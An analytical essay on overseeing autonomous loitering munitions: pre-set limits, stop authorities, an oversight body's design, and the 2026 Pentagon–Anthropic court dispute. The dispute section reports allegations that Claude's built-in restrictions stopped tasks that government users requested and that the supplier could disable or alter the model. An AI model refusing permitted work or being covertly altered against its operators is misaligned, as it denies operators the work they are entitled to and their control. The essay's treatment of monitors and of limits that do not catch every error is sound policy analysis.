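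A force could avoid the weighing with a stricter rule that forbids any attack when the camera detects a person nearby. That might work for an unattended radar. But a launcher usually has a crew, so the rule would either protect nearly every launcher or require the software to tell the crew from civilians, which is the problem it was supposed to avoid. Aler Tubella and colleagues acknowledge both difficulties in general terms, noting that some norms are easy to build in but hard to monitor, and that too coarse a box forbids acceptable behaviour.

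Schipper similarly argues that tests of observable behaviour suit limits such as search areas, no-strike zones, minimum intervals between attacks and the arming of the warhead. They don't suit distinction and proportionality, because the weapon's output looks the same whether it identified the target correctly or not. Schipper also counts "abort when uncertain" as measurable, but this is only partly true. A monitor can confirm that the weapon aborted whenever its confidence score fell below 0.9, but not that a score of 0.9 means the software is usually right.

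### Instructions recorded before contact is lost

Devitt's advance control directive is meant to supply some of the missing judgement before launch. It governs the weapon when nobody can communicate with it. The commander records the missions and conditions it covers, the legal obligations, the goals and acceptable risks, who is accountable for each function, and what the weapon must log. While out of contact, the weapon compares what its sensors detect with the scenarios in the directive and carries out the actions specified for them. It transfers its records when contact returns.

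Devitt's less controversial examples are torpedoes sent to disable a ship and robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. She argues that if a force can justify using an autonomous weapon, it should write a directive for it, but she doesn't endorse any particular weapon.

A directive can do more than a plain limit because it can contain conditions. For the valley, a commander might have written that the munition must hold its fire if a column of vehicles was moving away from the fighting. If the munition had carried a camera as well as its radar receiver, that instruction could have saved the families on the road.

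The main difficulty is unanticipated circumstances, as Devitt's own medical comparison illustrates. Advance care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but she cites a large body of evidence that does not link them to the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly and rarely follows the scenarios patients discussed. In a hospital, doctors and relatives can work out what the patient would have wanted, but a munition has only its recorded instructions. A commander also cannot list every case, because ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations and twenty produce more than a million.

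Devitt replies that a force can restrict a weapon to a few functions that people can plan for. A sensible default would be to hold fire whenever no scenario fits, but this works only if the weapon can detect that none fits. If villagers moved their clinic into a school on the morning of an attack, the weapon would match a radar outside the school to the scenario "radar, no clinic nearby" and attack without detecting anything unusual. Devitt accepts that it can be very hard to know in advance when such software is giving an untrustworthy reading.

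A more recent proposal has a similar weakness. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes having software check machine-readable legal instruments before an AI agent acts, and turning a military mission plan into such an instrument. The system would refer anything the instruments can't resolve to a responsible person, but a weapon that is out of contact can't reach that person.

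### Can limits take the supervisor's place?

British policy accepts limits set in advance as an alternative to live supervision, and they are the better safeguard against some errors. An automatic monitor works under jamming, reacts in a fraction of a second and is as reliable after 23 hours as at the start. A person at a screen adds little to a well-built monitor when the danger is that a munition will leave its permitted area, keep searching past a noon deadline or make a third attack when the commander allowed two.

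An automatic monitor compares a weapon's behaviour with its instructions, so a weapon can stay within every limit and still attack a civilian. The munition did this when it dived at the radar beside the refugees' road. The same can happen when software mistakes a lorry for a launcher, or when a friendly aircraft matches the settings of a ship's gun.

Limits on where and for how long a weapon operates can replace a supervisor when hardly anyone is in the area, as on an empty stretch of sea or during a brief search of a place that somebody has just checked. On land where people live and travel, these limits reduce the number of people at risk, but protecting those still at risk requires someone with information the weapon lacks.

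A force can estimate beforehand what the weapon could still attack within its limits. It could run the recognition software over fresh reconnaissance images of the search area and have analysts examine everything it flags. Examining 59 flags in the large valley, at 30 seconds each, would take about half an hour. The commander could then shrink the area, choose a different type of target or require approval for each attack. The results would go out of date as soon as the vehicles moved, so the check would be most useful just before a short search.

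## Designs for an institution that oversees weapons in operation

People inside a munition's search area still depend on somebody who has information the munition lacks and the power to act on it. The operator may fail them, and Verdiesen and her colleagues found no independent body that monitors weapons in use. Other dangerous activities have people whose job is to stop them when others want to continue, and four of these arrangements could serve as models.

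### Four existing powers to stop something

When an American range tests a missile, a range safety officer can destroy it in flight. Before launch, engineers draw lines on a map around the places that debris must not reach. During the flight, tracking data show where the missile would come down if its engine stopped at that moment. If that point crosses a line, the officer sends a destruct command. The officer works for the range rather than the missile team, and can make this decision without knowing what has gone wrong with the missile. When the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, its two boosters flew on out of control, and the range safety officer destroyed them 37 seconds later.

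Rules this simple also cause mistaken stops. In 2017 safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron, a small satellite launcher, because they had stopped receiving its data. The rocket was working properly, but a contractor had misconfigured some ground equipment.

In a coalition air campaign, each country keeps final authority over its own aircraft. It sends a senior officer, known as a red card holder, to the joint operations centre to refuse strikes that would break national rules. Another country may still carry out a refused strike. During the 1999 Kosovo war, the United States also planned some strikes outside NATO's shared process, so its allies had no chance to object. Red card holders also depend on information from their partners. A Dutch red card holder cleared the 2015 strike on Hawija, and a commission of inquiry led by Winnie Sorgdrager found in 2025 that the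 Dutch had relied heavily on American information.

Legal advisers work closer to the decision. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make them available to commanders when necessary, and in many forces an adviser works in the targeting cell and sees the same imagery and damage estimates as the planners. A good adviser can change a commander's mind within minutes. But the commander may ignore the advice, and the adviser belongs to the same force.

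Bodies that investigate accidents work much more slowly but can stop every aircraft of a type. On 29 November 2023 an American V-22 Osprey crashed off Japan, killing eight people. A week later, because of early signs that a part had failed, the US military grounded the whole fleet, which did not fly again until March 2024. Britain set up a Military Aviation Authority in 2010 after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. The inquiry found that cost-cutting had distracted people from keeping the aircraft safe, so the new authority was separate from the units that fly.

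| | Range safety officer | Red card holder | Legal adviser | Incident body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The range's own tracking and the missile's data | The coalition's target file | The planners' imagery and estimates | Wreckage, records and witnesses |
| Speed | Seconds | Minutes to days | Minutes to days | Days to months |
| Power | Destroys the missile | Withholds one country's forces | Advises | Grounds or restricts the type |
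| Independence | Separate from the launch team | Independent of the coalition commander, not of the home government | Inside the force, with some legal protection | Varies; strongest when outside the operating command |

### Twenty munitions over farmland

To compare them, suppose a brigade launches 20 loitering munitions at 2 p.m. to spend an hour searching farmland for rocket launchers. Each can attack once and will do so unless somebody stops it. The link to each munition works half the time, and periods with and without contact both last two minutes on average. Four things go wrong:

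- At 2.10 a munition's navigation fails and it heads for a village outside the search area, two minutes away.
- At 2.20 a munition picks out an ambulance and dives, 15 seconds from impact.
- At 2.30 families fleeing a bombardment start driving into the area.
- Throughout the hour, the software mistakes a common type of grain lorry for a launcher, and three munitions hit one.

A range safety officer is well suited to the case of the stray munition, because only the munition's position matters. The link has about an 80 per cent chance of working at some point in the two minutes before the munition reaches the village. An onboard monitor with a second source of navigation could do the same job without a link.

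Neither the operator nor an overseer can reliably save the ambulance in the earlier example. The operator needs 9 seconds to receive, judge and stop an attack, and the chance that the link works throughout a given 9 seconds is a little under half. An overseer who uses the same link is cut off whenever the operator is. The overseer might notice what the operator missed, but only while watching that particular munition. The force would protect ambulances better by making the munition wait for approval before it dives.

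The families' arrival leaves more time to act. If a legal adviser sees them on a reconnaissance drone's video and needs five minutes to persuade the commander, a recall order goes out at 2.35. Half the munitions receive it at once and nearly all within ten minutes. If attacks are spread evenly over the hour, about two would take place between the families' arrival and the recall. If a duty officer could halt the mission after one minute without persuading anybody, the expected number would fall below one.

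| Error | Range safety officer | Red card holder | Legal adviser | Incident body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray munition | Usually stops it | Too slow | Too slow | Can prevent a repeat |
| Ambulance | Might stop it | Too slow | Too slow | Can prevent a repeat |
| Families | Stops it only with news of civilian movements | Can demand a recall of national munitions | Stops it if the commander agrees | Too slow |
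| Grain lorries | Misses them unless somebody reviews the images | Can refuse the next mission | Can advise against the next mission | Can suspend the type |

These judgements are about an invented case, and real jamming would be less random. If jamming covered the whole area for the whole hour, no recall would get through.

### Suspending the weapon before the next launch

Hitting grain lorries is the only error in the example that continues from one day to the next. Suppose the brigade launches 20 munitions a day and three always hit grain lorries. If the oversight body took a week to act, as the American military did with the Osprey, there would be about 21 more such strikes. Acting overnight would prevent them all. The body would have much longer to act than a munition's dive lasts, but it would still have to act faster than government departments usually do.

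The body also has to decide how much evidence justifies suspending a weapon. If a weapon has a 5 per cent error rate in tests and performs the same in the field, it will still make three or more mistakes in a mission of 20 attacks about 7.5 per cent of the time, and four or more about 1.6 per cent of the time. If its error rate in the field has risen to 20 per cent, a rule that suspends it after three mistakes would detect the change on the first mission 79 per cent of the time, and a rule that waits for four would do so 59 per cent of the time. Three mistakes about the same type of lorry are stronger evidence of a fault than these figures suggest, because chance errors would probably involve different vehicles.

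The body could suspend only some uses of the munition, such as use on farmland or attacks without approval, until engineers correct the fault. Commanders would accept a partial suspension more easily than a complete ban, and it would reduce the temptation to hide mistakes.

All this depends on finding out what the munitions hit, which forces often don't do. A rule that counted only confirmed mistakes would reward a brigade for not investigating. The body could instead treat a mission as a failure if the brigade couldn't account for, say, a quarter of its attacks.

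### What the body would need

One institution could combine fast and slow oversight, with a duty officer who can halt a mission and a board that can suspend a type of weapon. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls for better mechanisms to monitor and trace military decisions. (Conroy wrote about advance control directives under the name Devitt.) For loitering munitions, these mechanisms have to start with records that survive the explosion.

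When a munition picks a target, it could send a record containing one small picture, its confidence score, position and software version, and the time. A 20-kilobyte record would take 1.6 seconds to send over a link of 100,000 bits per second. A munition without contact could pass the record to its neighbours or to an observation drone. Each record could include a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that the oversight body could tell if a record was missing. Copies should go straight to that body, because a brigade that controls the only copy can lose it, as the Dutch lost the Hawija imagery for a time.

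Witnesses need some protection as well. American military safety investigators can promise them that their statements won't lead to punishment, and a separate inquiry deals with discipline. The same division could work for autonomous weapons if investigators never extended the promise to the weapon's data, which a prosecutor looking into a possible war crime would still need.

The duty officer also needs information that does not come from the operator. The munitions' cameras might never show the families on the road. A separate feed could combine reconnaissance video with hospital locations and the movements that aid organisations report. This would be expensive, since brigades compete for reconnaissance drones. A body that had to borrow a drone from the commander would not be very independent.

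Written stop criteria would save arguments during a mission. For these munitions, the officer might have to order a halt if:

- a munition leaves the area and ignores an order to return
- two munitions pick the same type of civilian vehicle
- more than ten people whom the plan did not anticipate enter the area
- the separate feed fails for more than five minutes

The board should set the criteria and the commander should see them before launch. Under the second rule, an officer who checked the pictures as they arrived could halt the mission after two grain lorries. Some halts would be unnecessary, as with the Electron, so the munitions should circle and wait where they can instead of destroying themselves.

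The institution also has to be staffed around the clock. A year has 8,760 hours and a full-time employee works about 1,700 of them, so each post takes about five people. Ten posts would take about 50, roughly the size of the Pentagon's reduced test office. A force that can afford thousands of munitions can probably afford these salaries, but it would need people who understand both the software and combat.

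Protecting the institution from the command it oversees may be the hardest requirement to meet. American law forbids officials to interfere with military lawyers' independent advice, yet in February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force and said he didn't want roadblocks to the president's orders. Fixed terms, a separate budget and promotion decisions made outside the operating command would help, though a determined government could bypass all of them. Requiring the government to tell parliament or Congress about every dismissal would at least make the dismissals public.

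Independence also matters because the commander's plan can itself cause the harm. Conroy argues that some of the most shocking harm to civilians in current conflicts came from attacks that people planned meticulously and in which the AI did just what they asked. An officer who checks only whether munitions follow the plan would let such an attack continue.

### Delay, secrecy and divided command

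If attacks go ahead unless the duty officer orders a halt, such a body would delay only the missions that the officer stops. This matters because commanders could reasonably fear that it would slow every attack. Even one mistaken halt to a ship's defensive gun could be fatal, so the body should have no power over such a gun in action and should review the gun's behaviour afterwards.

Secrecy restricts public reporting more than it restricts oversight. The body's officers can hold security clearances, and Dutch prosecutors already receive military reports on the use of force. The body could publish how many missions it halted and how many weapons it suspended without revealing locations or targets.

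Divided command is a more serious worry, because soldiers who receive contradictory orders from two people may hesitate or obey the wrong one. Coalitions face a similar problem. Range safety officers avoid it because their only power is to call a halt. The body could likewise have no right to choose targets or launch anything. A commander who believed that a halt endangered troops could override it in writing, and the override would go to the board within a day. This would keep one person in charge but make warnings harder to ignore. A reckless commander could still carry on, so the board would need the power to suspend the weapon for the next mission, and the commander could not override that suspension.

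An enemy would certainly try to use the halt order. Besides encryption, a separate code for each mission would prevent an enemy from stopping every munition in the force with one stolen code. If munitions respond to a halt by circling, a successful false order wastes fuel and time, but the munitions are not necessarily lost. The body's offices would also become targets, so it would need a second site.

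None of this helps when there is no link. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, McFarland treats intervention as depending on enough information about the attack and enough ability to affect the weapon. Without a link, an overseer may still get the information from other sources but cannot affect the weapon. McFarland also treats the amount of intervention the law requires as a matter of managing risk. One risk he considers particular to autonomous weapons is a "runaway failure" that nobody can interrupt.

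On that view, the body has to do its work at launch. It could let a munition search without a link for an hour over open sea but for only ten minutes near farms, or refuse the launch until the brigade had set up a relay.

Permissions that expire would give the body some control even when its orders cannot get through. Each munition would launch with permission to attack for ten minutes, and every contact would renew it. To halt the mission, the duty officer would withhold the renewal, and every munition still in the air would stop attacking within ten minutes. With the outages in the example, one or two of the 20 would lose permission at some point even though nobody wanted to stop them. An enemy who jammed the whole area could stop them all, so this compromise suits places where civilians are likely to appear, not every battlefield.

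### Could the supplier oversee its own software?

The company that built a weapon's software may understand the software's mistakes better than the force that uses the weapon. In 2026 a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models, tested how much say a supplier can have over military use of its product.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The rules for the Pentagon's use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two, arguing among other things that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare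 reliably. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) recounts. Scientific American describes Claude at the time as a system that summarised information and was not connected to anything that could launch an attack.

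The government argued on security grounds that a supplier with its own conditions might fail the armed forces at a critical moment. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had claimed an "approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. MeriTalk reports that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said operational control belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, similarly objects to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

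Two courts assessed this argument differently. On 27 August the California district court set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage rules. It also treated as undisputed that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon deployed it.

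On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a separate exclusion by two votes to one. The law behind this exclusion covers manipulation by "any person", while the law in the California case concerned sabotage by "an adversary". In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the majority noted that restrictions Anthropic had built into Claude had more than once stopped tasks government users requested, and that a dispute over an operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform. The California ruling describes one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, as a problem with the commercial version that Anthropic worked promptly to fix. It also records that Anthropic had told the Pentagon it had no objection to Claude's use in the operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case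 Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that it had no remote off switch, and the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as aimed at deceptive, subversive acts, not at a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority's reading creates uncertainty for other suppliers. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

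Neither court had to decide whether a supplier would oversee attacks well, but on the facts in the California ruling, Anthropic would have done it poorly, because it could neither see how the Pentagon used Claude nor stop it. Giving Anthropic a live feed and an off switch would solve that problem but make the government's argument much stronger. A company answers to its owners, may be negotiating its next contract with the force it would be checking, and would hold a switch that an enemy could try to steal. Calling its headquarters would also take longer than the ambulance's 15 seconds.

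The government's argument is much weaker against a public body, whose officers would belong to the state, take their powers from law and have no product to sell. The argument also doesn't justify a force ignoring what a supplier knows. If a company considers its model too unreliable for a task, that is the kind of warning an incident board needs before a launch.

Civil aviation already separates the two roles. Manufacturers must report certain faults, and a public authority decides whether to ground the aircraft. A weapons supplier could have the same duty to report faults, and in return the force would send it the records of mistaken attacks. In the farmland example, the supplier could find out why its software mistook grain lorries for launchers, and the board would decide whether the munitions flew the next day.
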